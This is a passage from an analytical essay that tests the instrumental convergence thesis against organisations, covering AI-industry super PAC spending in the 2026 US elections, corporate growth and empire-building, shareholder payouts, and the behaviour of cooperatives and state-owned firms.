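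Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. As a bill, the Act would have required AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and would have banned the release of "high-risk models". Leading the Future argued that such state laws would slow American progress and help China. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network spent more than \$8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about \$15 million in his support. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* counts \$19.26 million from committees with ties to Anthropic.

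In June 2026 Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35.0 per cent to 39.1. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one opponent out of Congress without gaining an obvious ally. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against reading the result as a simple success for the spending. Nobody can tell how Bores would have done without spending by either side, because the attacks made him nationally known and brought him most of his outside support.

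The strategy came from Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake built up a very large fund to punish candidates who opposed the industry and reward those who might help it. The main purpose of such spending is to deter other politicians from proposing rules, since a few expensive defeats might discourage many of them. If this worked, it would be a cheap way to gain influence, and only a small part of that influence would be visible in election results.

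### The November elections

The November elections showed little sign of deterrence. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the architects of AI laws in Colorado and California, won House seats with help from Public First, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two-thirds of voters told exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. These results gave politicians reason to fear the public more than the super PACs.

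AI super PACs spent \$79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, most of it before November (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The groups themselves report higher totals, more than \$63 million for Public First and at least \$54 million for Leading the Future, probably because they include spending outside congressional races. By either count, the two networks spent many times what OpenAI and Anthropic reported for lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

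Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. The difference is weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave widely to candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest such spending was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent \$4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost.

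Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent over \$2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

Brockman had given Leading the Future \$25 million and planned to give as much again, but he withdrew the second gift after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. This shows that employees can restrain a company's leaders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

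### Lost fights over state law

Many technology companies want Congress to pass a federal law that would pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. They have mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

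The industry did better with the president. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Issue One counts the order among the technology sector's biggest wins of the year, but overstates its effect by calling it a moratorium on AI regulation, since an executive order can't repeal a state's laws.

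Colorado is a more plausible success for the industry. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits by xAI and the Justice Department, the state replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that relies on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for privacy and civil liberties, said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Legislators may have had other reasons for the change, so the timing doesn't prove that the suits caused it.

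The closest thing to a national standard is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that covers only developers training models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the elections, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let more protective state laws stand.

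A group that mainly wants to prevent federal rules may not need to win many elections. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, and Democrats will hold 56 seats. Kang and others have also found that lobbying is more effective against a policy than for one. But the 60-vote requirement also makes it hard for the industry to pass a federal law pre-empting state laws, so a deadlocked Congress would leave those laws in force.

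### Serving a mission or seeking influence

On one reading, the AI developers are pursuing their missions through politics. If Anthropic's leaders think careless development could endanger everyone, lobbying for safety rules is a means to the company's stated purpose. Brockman could believe just as sincerely that conflicting state laws would delay technology that benefits humanity. Goal Pursuit predicts this behaviour in organizations with public missions.

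The other reading is that these companies and their backers would want influence whatever their missions were. A company with billions of dollars invested in AI gains from having allies in Congress, and each side's position suits its business. A single national rulebook would be cheaper for OpenAI to follow than many state ones. Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer and might gain if the law required its competitors to be careful too. If profit is the final goal, the two companies add little to the evidence from Microsoft and Google. If the lobbying serves no settled goal and began because rivals were doing it, it would not support instrumental convergence.

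Anthropic and OpenAI have almost the same mission, yet Anthropic and OpenAI's president helped fund opposite sides of the Bores race. A company's mission alone therefore doesn't determine which policies its leaders will support. The two sides' methods were much more alike than their policies. Their political networks, Leading the Future and Public First, each raised tens of millions of dollars, set up one arm for each party and concentrated on primaries. However, Public First was started partly to counter Leading the Future, so rivalry explains some of the similarity.

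The most useful evidence would be a position that serves a company's mission but reduces its income. Anthropic's support for chip export controls doesn't qualify, because Nvidia loses the sales and Anthropic's Chinese competitors lose the chips. Support for audits is somewhat better evidence, since Anthropic and OpenAI would have to undergo them, though smaller rivals might find them harder to afford. The requests Anthropic's lobbyists made after the government halted Fable would be more revealing still, but lobbying reports don't have to include them.

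The rewritten FRONTIER Act may test whether the two developers seek influence for profit or for their missions. Besides protecting stronger state laws, it would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to reporting cited in Lau and Frame's roundup. This work is commercially valuable to both developers, but it is also the work on which their public statements about safety give them the strongest reason to accept outside checks. Profit would be the better explanation if a company called for mandatory safety rules in general and then lobbied to remove these requirements, while support for them at real commercial cost would be evidence that it seeks influence to serve its mission.

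## Whether firms seek to grow

The thesis predicts that organizations will seek resources, which are on Bostrom's list, as well as political influence. A company usually acquires resources by growing, which means adding staff, sales or assets. If resources help with almost any project, most firms should want to expand, whatever their owners' goals are.

Whether growth supports the thesis depends on whose goal it serves. A restaurant owner who opens a second branch to earn more money is using growth as a means to the firm's final goal. If a hired manager opens the branch to get a larger salary, and the branch loses money, the firm has grown without advancing anything its owners value. The growth may be instrumental for the manager, but it isn't an example of instrumental convergence at the level of the firm.

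### What founders of small firms want

Hurst and Pugsley (2011), in *What Do Small Businesses Do?*, used a survey of 1,214 Americans who were setting up a business in 2005 and 2006. Interviewers asked each founder whether she wanted the business to be "as large as possible" or "a size I can manage myself or with a few key employees". Only 24.3 per cent wanted it to be as large as possible. Neither answer suited a founder who hoped for fifty employees, but few founders hoped for that many. The median founder expected to have four employees after five years, and three quarters expected ten or fewer.

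The founders could also give up to two reasons for starting the business. About half (50.5 per cent) mentioned benefits other than money, such as being their own boss or setting their own hours. About 41 per cent mentioned a good business idea or a new product, and only 34 per cent income. Small firms therefore have more varied final goals than listed companies, which makes them a better test of whether firms with a wide range of goals seek to grow.

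Growth would hinder many of these goals. A plumber who wants to choose her own hours wouldn't get closer to that by hiring and supervising thirty others. She might still welcome more money, but the survey asked about the size of the firm, not the income founders hoped for. The answers are therefore evidence against growth, but not money, as a convergent goal for firms.

Most small firms stay small, as their founders expect. In a 2003 Federal Reserve survey, only 21 per cent of firms with fewer than 20 employees had added staff over the previous three years. Another survey followed firms founded in 2004. Among those that survived four years, 42 per cent had added staff, but fewer than 4 per cent had added more than ten people.

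According to Chicago Booth's *Many Entrepreneurs Don't Need Subsidies*, Hurst and Pugsley reject the idea that small businesses would generally grow faster if they had more cash. Their survey supports them, because the founders stated modest aims at the outset. But some founders may have wanted to grow and lowered their aims because they expected banks to turn them down.

The type of business probably matters more. About two thirds of small firms are in 40 of 294 industries, including law, dentistry, plumbing and restaurants, where a firm can do well without becoming large. Hurst and Pugsley's model predicts that people who care most about independence will choose such industries. If so, their firms stay small partly because the owners wanted what a small firm offers, and not only because the industry limits growth.

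### Why listed companies look more ambitious

Studies of corporate behaviour mostly use listed companies, because those have to publish their accounts. The 2017 count of firms that lobby covered 7,646 listed companies, while the United States had about 6 million firms with paid employees in 2007. A company usually lists its shares after it has already grown, often to pay for further growth, so these studies include almost no founders who never wanted to expand.

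A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a million people found firms, and 24.3 per cent of them want to grow as large as possible. If one in 500 of the ambitious founders ends up with a listed company, compared with one in 50,000 of the others (both rates are invented), the numbers of listed companies are

$$\frac{243{,}000}{500} = 486 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{757{,}000}{50{,}000} \approx 15.$$

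A researcher who studied only the listed companies would find that 97 per cent had ambitious founders and might conclude that nearly all firms seek to grow.

The answer also depends on whether one counts firms or resources. In 2007 about 90 per cent of American firms with employees had fewer than 20, but they provided only about 20 per cent of jobs. Goal Pursuit concerns a wide range of agents, so the number of firms is the right figure for testing it, and most firms don't pursue growth. But the minority that does can still end up employing most of the workforce. Hurst and Pugsley point out that almost all the new jobs in American retailing between 2003 and 2005 came from a relatively small number of firms.

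### Managers who gain from size

In large companies, the person who decides whether to expand usually owns little of the firm. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, cite a sample of large public American firms in which 90 per cent of chief executives owned less than 5 per cent of the company. A chief executive who owns 1 per cent of a firm bears one cent of every dollar the firm loses on a bad investment.

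Several economists have argued that such managers will make their companies too big, a tendency often called empire-building. Baumol, in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959), suggested that managers try to maximize sales, as long as profits are high enough to keep shareholders content. Marris, in *The Economic Theory of "Managerial" Capitalism* (1964), argued that they pursue growth and hold back mainly because a low share price might attract a takeover. Jensen, in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), focused on the cash left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders want this cash paid out, but managers have an incentive to spend it on expansion, because a larger company gives them more power and usually more pay.

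Suppose a company has \$100 million to spend and four projects, each costing \$25 million, with yearly returns of 15, 12, 9 and 6 per cent. Its shareholders could earn 8 per cent elsewhere at similar risk. A company that served them would fund the three better projects and pay out the remaining \$25 million. If the chief executive funds all four, the company grows by an extra \$25 million and its shareholders lose \$500,000 a year. He owns 1 per cent of the company, so he loses only \$5,000 a year, and he comes out ahead if running a larger company raises his salary by more than that. Only the three better projects are evidence that the firm uses growth as a means to its final goal.

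Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005), in *Firm Expansion and CEO Pay*, found that chief executives tend to earn more after expanding their companies. They ranked chief executives by how much their companies had grown through issuing new shares over three years. Those in the top quarter later earned about a third more than those in the bottom quarter, after allowing for share performance. Higher pay also followed shareholder returns that stayed in the company, but not returns paid out as dividends. This shows that managers have an incentive to build empires, but not that they respond to it. Boards may pay more at larger companies because the job is harder.

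### What takeovers cost shareholders

Takeovers are the fastest way to grow, and some have cost the buyers' shareholders a great deal. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, measured how share prices moved when companies announced acquisitions. Between 1998 and 2001 the buyers' shareholders lost \$240 billion, or 12 cents per dollar spent on acquisitions, compared with \$7 billion in the whole of the 1980s.

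The buyers lost \$134 billion more than the companies they bought gained, so investors thought the deals had made the two sides worth less in total. Overpaying for sound businesses would only have moved value from the buyers to the sellers.

These figures come close to what the empire-building theories predict, but they have other explanations. A few deals with very large losses account for the total, and without them the buyers' shareholders would have gained. Moeller and colleagues also think that part of the loss probably came from investors lowering their estimate of what the buyers were worth apart from the deals. *How have M&As Changed?*, a review of research on the takeover wave that peaked in 2000, reports that many buyers paid with overvalued shares. Paying in shares can suggest to investors that the buyer's managers think those shares are overpriced. Some managers may also have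 overestimated the value of what they were buying, in which case they were pursuing their shareholders' goal badly.

Returns also depended on the type of purchase. NBER's *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions*, a summary of related work by the same economists, gives losses of \$257 billion over twenty years on purchases of listed companies. On average, though, shareholders gained when their company bought a private firm, and purchases of subsidiaries also produced gains overall. A manager who only wanted size would have little reason to prefer these better deals. It seems likely that much of this growth served shareholders and that a minority of spectacular deals did not.

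### Managers with less to fear

How managers behave when shareholders have less control over them is more direct evidence of what managers want. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed "business combination" laws, which made hostile takeovers much harder. The target's managers usually lose their jobs in such a takeover, so the laws made those jobs safer. If fear of takeover had been keeping managers from expanding their companies, as Marris argued, the companies should have grown after the laws passed.

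Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this with data on individual factories. The laws applied to companies based on where they were incorporated, which is often not where they operate. Two factories in New York might therefore share a local economy, while only one belonged to a company incorporated in a state that had just passed a law. The difference between them after the law passed is an estimate of its effect.

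The companies protected from takeovers did not grow. They closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Wages rose by about 1 per cent for production workers and 4 per cent for white-collar staff, while productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that managers may prefer a "quiet life". Opening and closing factories is hard work, and higher wages may help managers avoid conflict with employees.

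Companies that feared a takeover had often lobbied for these laws. Aetna, an insurer, promoted Connecticut's law, and executives of the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's. Managers sought political influence, but they used it to keep their positions. In Bostrom's terms this looks more like self-preservation than resource acquisition, and the managers benefited at the expense of the shareholders.

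Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, studied the same kind of law but found that protected companies made 27 per cent more acquisitions than comparable companies. They say earlier studies missed this because of statistical errors. The factory data might also have missed some of the growth because they covered only manufacturing. A steelmaker that bought a hotel chain, for example, would have gained no factories.

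But the acquisitions look more like protection against failure than empire-building. By Jensen's argument, the companies with the most spare cash should have bought the most. Gormley and Matsa found the increase only among companies with above-average debt or below-average cash flow, which were in greater danger of bankruptcy. About two thirds of the extra purchases took the buyer into a new industry, which protects it if its main business fails. Chief executives under 55, who had more of their careers left to lose, made most of the extra purchases. Managers who bought more companies were less likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years, while shareholders lost an average of 1.2 per cent around each announcement.

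For these managers, growth was a means to job security. That fits instrumental convergence in individuals, since keeping a job helps with many things a person might want. For the firm, it is evidence that growth worked against the owners' goal.

*Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2010) finds that the quiet-life result depends on competition. After the anti-takeover laws, wages, overheads and other costs rose only in industries with weak competition, and companies with strong competitors showed no significant fall in performance. The companies with few competitors and less to fear from takeovers were slightly closer to the conditions in which Bostrom expected unlimited acquisition. Their managers typically relaxed, which counts against the idea that managers want to expand and are only waiting for the chance.

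### Profits that companies give away

Another sign of what companies want is what they do with their profits. A company can pay its shareholders a dividend, or it can buy back some of its own shares, which gives cash to the shareholders who sell. The United States taxes buybacks at 1 per cent, after subtracting the value of new shares that the company issues. S&P Global (2025), which publishes the S&P 500 index of large American companies, calculated that this tax reduced the companies' operating earnings by 0.39 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. If $N$ stands for net buybacks and $E$ for operating earnings, then

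$$0.01N = 0.0039E, \quad\text{so that}\quad N = 0.39E.$$

S&P Global also reports that the companies paid out \$399.7 billion in total that quarter, \$165.2 billion of it in dividends. Buybacks were therefore \$234.5 billion before subtracting new shares. Since $N$ can't be larger than this, $E$ was at most about \$601 billion, and the companies paid out at least

$$\frac{399.7}{601} \approx 66\%$$

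of their operating earnings. Over the year to June 2025 the payments came to a record \$1.652 trillion.

Payouts have stayed high since then. American companies paid \$183.5 billion in dividends and spent \$266.7 billion on buybacks in the first quarter of 2026, according to Mein Geld's *Globale Dividenden steigen im ersten Quartal 2026 um 10,1 Prozent*. Dividends rose to \$186.8 billion in the next quarter, according to Randall's *US dividend growth hits 8.7% in Q2 as AI cash flows surge* (2026).

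These companies pay out about two thirds of what they earn, which a firm storing up resources for its own ends would not do. If their final goal is to enrich shareholders, the payouts directly serve that goal, and keeping the money makes sense only while the company can earn more with it than shareholders could elsewhere. The payouts therefore fit Goal Pursuit, which requires only that firms seek resources as a means, but they are harder to reconcile with any claim that firms accumulate without limit.

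Defenders of the stronger claim can reply that shareholders force companies to pay out cash. Shareholders elect the directors, and a company that keeps a lot of cash may attract a takeover by someone who wants to distribute it. Gormley and Matsa's results support this reply, since companies increased their cash holdings by an average of 13 per cent after the state laws reduced the threat of takeover. That increase is more like a larger safety reserve than a hoard, but the laws removed only one source of pressure, so managers who answered to nobody might have kept more. Cooperatives and public agencies, which have no outside investors to pay, need a separate test.

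Managers can also benefit from payouts. Many executives' bonuses depend on earnings per share, and a company that buys back 4 per cent of its shares raises that figure by just over 4 per cent without earning any more. In the second quarter of 2025, 17.3 per cent of companies in the index had reduced their share count by at least 4 per cent over a year. Executives paid this way may buy back shares without shareholders forcing them to.

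Alphabet and Meta are useful cases because other shareholders can't outvote their founders, who hold most of the votes through special classes of shares. Both companies still bought back shares on a large scale for years and began paying dividends in 2024. The founders had their own reason to return this money to shareholders, since they own large stakes and received part of it.

Both companies then cut their buybacks while spending more on AI, according to a machine-written news item, 金融界's *鲁宾称2026年前三季度标普500成分股公司回购8254亿美元，创同期历史新高* (2026). It puts buybacks across the S&P 500 at a record \$825.4 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. Buybacks are easier to cut than dividends, which shareholders expect to continue, as a fund manager explains in La Nación's *Recompras de acciones y dividendos*. The founders evidently kept more money once they saw a use for it, as one would expect if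 they treat resources as a means. It is less clear whether they expect the spending to be profitable or want their companies to lead in AI even at their shareholders' expense.

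## Cooperatives, mutuals and state-owned firms compared with investor-owned firms

Founders and shareholders of listed companies mostly want profit. Firms with other kinds of owner are a better test of instrumental convergence, because a cooperative dairy and an investor-owned dairy can sell the same milk in the same town but benefit different people.

| Form | Who chooses the leaders | Main purpose |
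|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned company | Shareholders, usually one vote per share | Profit for shareholders |
| Worker cooperative | Workers who are members, one vote each | Income and secure jobs for members |
| Credit union | Account holders, one vote each | Cheap loans and good savings rates |
| Farm cooperative | Farmers who sell or buy through it | Better prices for those farmers |
| Electric cooperative | Its customers | Cheap and reliable power |
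| Mutual insurer | Policyholders | Affordable insurance |
| State-owned firm | Ministers or a state agency | Whatever the government wants, such as revenue, jobs or cheap fuel |

These purposes overlap more than the table suggests. Dairy farmers want income much as shareholders do, so a farm cooperative that lobbies for higher milk prices is only slightly better evidence than an investor-owned firm that does the same. State-owned firms differ most from investor-owned firms, because a government may accept losses to keep a shipyard open. Owners can also have less control in practice than they do formally. Few policyholders vote in a mutual insurer's elections, which leaves its managers free to pursue their own goals.

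### Why a worker-run firm might stay small

In 1958 the economist Benjamin Ward published a model of a firm run by its workers, which he later reprinted in *The Firm in Illyria* (Ward, 1977). He assumed that the members share the firm's income equally and choose the size that makes each share largest. Suppose that a firm with $L$ workers has yearly sales of $a\sqrt{L}$, in thousands of dollars, where $a$ rises in step with the price of its product. If its fixed costs are $F$, each member receives

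$$y = \frac{a\sqrt{L} - F}{L},$$

which is largest when $\sqrt{L} = 2F/a$. An investor-owned firm that pays a wage $w$ instead maximizes $a\sqrt{L} - wL - F$, so it hires until $\sqrt{L} = a/2w$. The table compares the two when fixed costs are \$1.6 million and the wage is \$40,000 (all figures are invented).

| | Cooperative's members | Income per member | Investor-owned firm's workers | Profit |
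|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 640$ | 25 | \$64,000 | 64 | \$960,000 |
| $a = 800$ (price 25 per cent higher) | 16 | \$100,000 | 100 | \$2.4 million |

The cooperative is smaller than the investor-owned firm, and it shrinks when business improves. With 16 members and the higher price, a seventeenth member would add about \$98,000 to sales, but her equal share would be nearly \$100,000, so each existing member would lose about \$90 a year. An investor who paid her \$40,000 would gain about \$58,000.

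This result depends on the newcomer becoming a member. If the 16 members could hire outsiders at \$40,000, they would hire 84 of them, reach the same 100 workers as the investor-owned firm and earn \$190,000 each. Members who care only about their own income therefore have as much reason to grow as investors do, provided that they can hire workers without making them members. Laws often limit such hiring. Uruguayan worker cooperatives lose tax advantages if they have more than one permanent employee for every five members, and Italian ones must pay at least half of their wages to members.

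### What cooperatives did when prices changed

The plywood mills of the American Pacific Northwest come close to Ward's setting, because cooperatives and investor-owned mills there made the same product from the same kind of logs. Craig and Pencavel (*The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives*, 1992) collected data on 41 mills in Washington State, 11 of them cooperatives, for alternate years from 1968 to 1986. They estimated how each kind of mill responded when the price of plywood rose.

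| Change for a 10 per cent higher plywood price | Investor-owned, no union | Investor-owned, with union | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | −0.2% | +1.9% | +9.4% |
| Employment | +6.1% | +7.0% | +0.3% |
| Output | +15.1% | +18.2% | +9.1% |

Contrary to Ward's model, the cooperatives didn't cut jobs or output. They also hired almost no one, and members took the gain as higher pay. The figures for non-union mills are imprecise because there were only nine, but the contrast with the unionized mills is clear.

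*Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) found a milder version of this pattern in Italy, comparing about 2,000 worker cooperatives with over 150,000 conventional workplaces between 1982 and 1994. When a firm's sales were temporarily 10 per cent above trend, employment rose by almost 4 per cent in conventional firms and by about 2.5 per cent in cooperatives. Pay rose by about 1 per cent in cooperatives and by less than half that in conventional firms.

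Ward's model also makes a less famous prediction, that a cooperative with higher fixed costs should take on more members to share them. If the invented firm's fixed costs rose from \$1.6 million to \$2 million at the higher price, its best size would rise from 16 members to 25. Pencavel and colleagues found that employment in Italian cooperatives was almost unrelated to fixed costs. They used long-term debt payments as an imperfect measure of these costs, but the model's two most distinctive predictions still fit the data poorly.

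One reason may be that members don't vote to expel one another. If everyone has the same chance of being chosen, a vote for layoffs puts each voter's own job at risk. Alves, Burdin and Dean (*Workplace democracy and job flows*, 2016) found that Uruguayan worker-run firms created and ended jobs for hired workers at high rates but rarely did so for members. Members apparently valued security as well as income, and much of the adjustment to changes in demand fell on hired workers.

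### Whether cooperatives stay small or fail

Cooperatives are not especially small. In *What Do We Really Know About Workers' Cooperatives?*, Pérotin (2015) reports that the median Italian cooperative in the 1994 data had 153 workers, compared with 72 for the median conventional firm. Cooperative plywood mills were also slightly larger than the industry average, and Spanish worker cooperatives averaged 12.6 workers, compared with 9.2 for all firms with employees.

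Larger size is weak evidence that cooperatives seek growth, because many countries set a minimum number of members for them. In Uruguay the minimum is six, while 85 per cent of conventional firms there start with fewer than six workers, so a cooperative can be larger than the average firm without growing. The evidence on growth is mixed. Uruguayan cooperatives added workers faster than conventional firms when the comparison left out the smallest firms, but among firms that stayed open throughout the period, conventional ones grew faster.

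Economists have also suggested that cooperatives are rare because they tend to fail. Members may prefer higher pay now to investment that will pay off after they retire, and banks may hesitate to lend to a firm whose members set their own wages. *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (Burdín, 2013) uses Uruguayan social security records to compare 223 worker-run firms with about 28,900 conventional ones, all founded between 1997 and 2009. By the end of the period, 40.4 per cent of the worker-run firms had closed, compared with 53 per cent of the conventional ones.

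Part of that gap comes from size and taxes, since tiny firms close more often and the worker-run firms didn't pay the employer's payroll tax for their members. Burdín therefore left out firms with fewer than six workers and controlled for each firm's tax burden. At any given age, a worker-run firm was still 29 per cent less likely to close. The advantage came from firms in services, and there was no significant difference in manufacturing or transport.

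The cooperatives' survival advantage was slightly larger in Uruguay's boom of 2004 to 2007 than in its economic crisis of 1999 to 2002. This suggests that members keeping bad firms open because they had nowhere else to work was not the only reason for it. Steadier employment accounted for about a third of the advantage. The published version, *Are worker-managed firms more likely to fail than conventional enterprises?* (Burdin, 2014), also links survival to steady employment. However, the records can't rule out that workers who chose to found a cooperative were unusually committed.

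The Uruguayan firms therefore protected their existence at least as well as investor-owned firms did, without showing the same tendency to grow. Of Bostrom's instrumental goals, their behaviour fits self-preservation better than resource acquisition.

### How Mondragon grew

The best-known exception is Mondragon, a group of cooperatives based in the Basque Country of Spain. Orain's *Mondragon Corporation sales increased to 11,322 million euros in 2025* (2026) reports a net profit of €618.8 million for the year. According to the group's magazine, TU Lankide, its industrial and retail cooperatives employed 71,415 people, and good jobs are one of the group's main objectives. Adding jobs at home is close to a final goal for an organization with that objective, so it is poor evidence that growth is a convergent instrumental goal.

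Mondragon's expansion abroad is more informative, because most of the people it hired there didn't become members. According to Pérotin, by 2015 the group had 110 cooperatives and 289 non-cooperative subsidiaries, and only 40.3 per cent of its workers were members. Ward's model allows this kind of growth when members can hire outsiders. Bretos Fernández and Errasti Amozarrain (2016) conclude that the subsidiaries made the cooperatives more competitive, created jobs in the Basque Country and abroad, and helped the group through the economic crisis. Growth was a means to the members' ends, as Goal Pursuit predicts, and the members gave up some of the group's cooperative character to achieve it.

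Errasti, Bretos and colleagues (2018) describe the older degeneration thesis, which holds that cooperatives must either fail commercially or turn into ordinary firms. Mondragon partly fits this thesis. In another paper, Errasti, Bretos and Marcuello (2018) drew on 75 interviews at two of the group's multinational cooperatives to explain why their foreign subsidiaries had not become cooperatives. Managers blamed legal and institutional barriers, but the researchers trace the decision against conversion to power relations within the group. As in the numerical example, existing members stood to lose from conversion because each new member would have had a vote and a share of the income.

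But the change can go the other way. At a car-parts subsidiary in Tafalla, in the neighbouring region of Navarre, 485 of 688 workers had become member-owners by 2014, according to GEO, a website about cooperatives. Mondragon also still acts on some commitments that a group run only for profit would probably drop. Its cooperatives partly cover one another's losses and move workers from struggling cooperatives to others, according to Mondragon's *Annual Report 2025*. But when the group's appliance maker, Fagor Electrodomésticos, ran out of money in 2013, the other cooperatives refused to keep financing it and it went bankrupt.

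### Cooperatives and mutuals in politics

Cooperatives depend heavily on special laws, so they have strong reasons to seek influence. Italian cooperatives formed a confederation in 1886 whose main job, according to Pencavel and colleagues, was to pressure the government. It won exemptions from some taxes and favourable access to public works contracts. Cooperatives gained further tax advantages in the 1970s, and the state helped young people start almost 1,300 of them between 1977 and 1979. The movement had wide ideological support, so politicians may have granted some of these favours without much pressure.

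In the United States, America's Credit Unions, the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association and mutual insurers such as New York Life are registered to lobby, and each has typically reported spending more than \$1 million a year. Microsoft spent far more, \$10.1 million in 2025, but the two associations represent hundreds or thousands of small organizations that mostly don't lobby alone.

Credit unions have lobbied over their membership rules and their tax exemption, both of which their form depends on. In February 1998 the Supreme Court sided with banks and ruled that a federal credit union couldn't combine unrelated groups, such as the employees of several companies, in one membership. Credit unions mobilized their members, and by August Congress had changed the law to allow it. They sought influence to grow, although they had no shareholders to enrich. In 2025, when Congress was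 looking for money to pay for tax cuts, they campaigned successfully to keep their exemption from federal income tax. Banks argue that large credit unions no longer deserve the exemption because they now behave so much like banks.

Dairy cooperatives, led by Associated Milk Producers, had pledged \$2 million to President Nixon's re-election campaign when the Department of Agriculture announced in March 1971 that it would keep the federal support price for milk at \$4.66 per hundred pounds. Nixon met dairy leaders on 23 March, and two days later the department raised the price to \$4.93. Nixon later said that Congress would have forced an increase anyway, and many members had sponsored bills to do so. The Watergate investigations exposed the affair, and Associated Milk Producers pleaded guilty to making illegal campaign contributions.

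The pledge is strong evidence that the cooperatives sought influence, whatever it achieved. It also bears on how far they would go to get it, since their leaders broke the law even though they served farmers instead of investors. But the farmers wanted a higher price for their product, so the case shows convergence between two kinds of business owner more than between organizations with very different final goals.

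### State-owned firms and the soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai explained why state-owned firms might grow too much. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it closes when it can't cover its costs. Its constraint is soft if it expects the state to rescue it with subsidies, tax relief or cheap loans. Suppose a project costs \$100 million and has an even chance of returning \$160 million or nothing. The average return is \$80 million, so an owner who bears the losses will refuse. If the state covers the loss, the firm has an even chance of gaining \$60 million and no risk of loss, so it will go ahead.

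Kornai observed that managers in socialist economies wanted almost unlimited investment. He also argued that a soft budget constraint changes how managers spend their time, because bargaining with officials can gain them more than cutting costs. His account fits Goal Pursuit, since firms seek resources and influence together, but the managers' own preference for larger organizations may also explain this behavior.

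Some state-owned firms have also expanded abroad on a large scale. ChemChina bought the Swiss seed and pesticide company Syngenta for \$43 billion in 2017, years after the Chinese government began encouraging its companies to invest overseas. The government may have wanted Syngenta's technology to secure China's food supply, in which case the purchase was a means to a public goal. ChemChina might not have sought to expand without that encouragement.

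If state ownership generally made firms grow faster, we would expect growth to slow after privatization. Megginson, Nash and van Randenborgh (1994) studied 61 companies from 18 countries whose governments had sold shares to the public, and found that sales, investment and employment all rose after the sale. Governments may have chosen their most promising companies to sell, but the result makes it hard to argue that state-owned firms always have a stronger drive to expand than investor-owned ones. Some ministers would rather a state-owned railway avoid trouble and need little public money than expand.

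State-owned firms can seek influence without hiring lobbyists, because officials already appoint their leaders, approve their budgets and meet them regularly. In March 2013 the Chinese government made Jiang Jiemin, the chairman of the country's largest state oil company, head of the commission that supervises China's main state-owned firms. An oil company would normally have to lobby or recruit officials to get a friendly regulator. Jiang lost the post within months in a corruption investigation.

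When a foreign government makes the decision, state-owned firms use the same methods as investor-owned firms. In 2005 the Chinese state-controlled oil company CNOOC offered \$18.5 billion for the American company Unocal and hired lobbyists in Washington to defend the bid. It withdrew after strong opposition in Congress.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, show how badly the lobbying register can mislead. They had shareholders and spent well over \$100 million on lobbying in the decade before the financial crisis. In September 2008 the government took control of both, their regulator ordered them to stop lobbying immediately, and the Treasury promised each up to \$100 billion to cover its losses. Their reported lobbying fell to nothing just as they became dependent on the government, whose officials now dealt with them directly. The Treasury also required them to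 shrink the mortgage portfolios they held, so a state owner can restrain a firm's growth as well as fund it.

### Shared law, shared markets and conversion

Firms of every form sought political favours when a decision mattered to them, but they were less alike in their approach to growth. Investor-owned mills hired when prices rose, cooperatives raised members' pay, and the growth of state-owned firms depended on what ministers wanted. The similarities could have causes other than the usefulness of influence and resources.

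Law explains part of the pattern. Special tax treatment gives cooperatives something to defend, and a legal minimum membership makes them look larger. But the law can't fully explain their lobbying, since cooperatives helped to obtain many of these rules. Some laws, such as the limits on hired workers, also make the ownership forms less alike.

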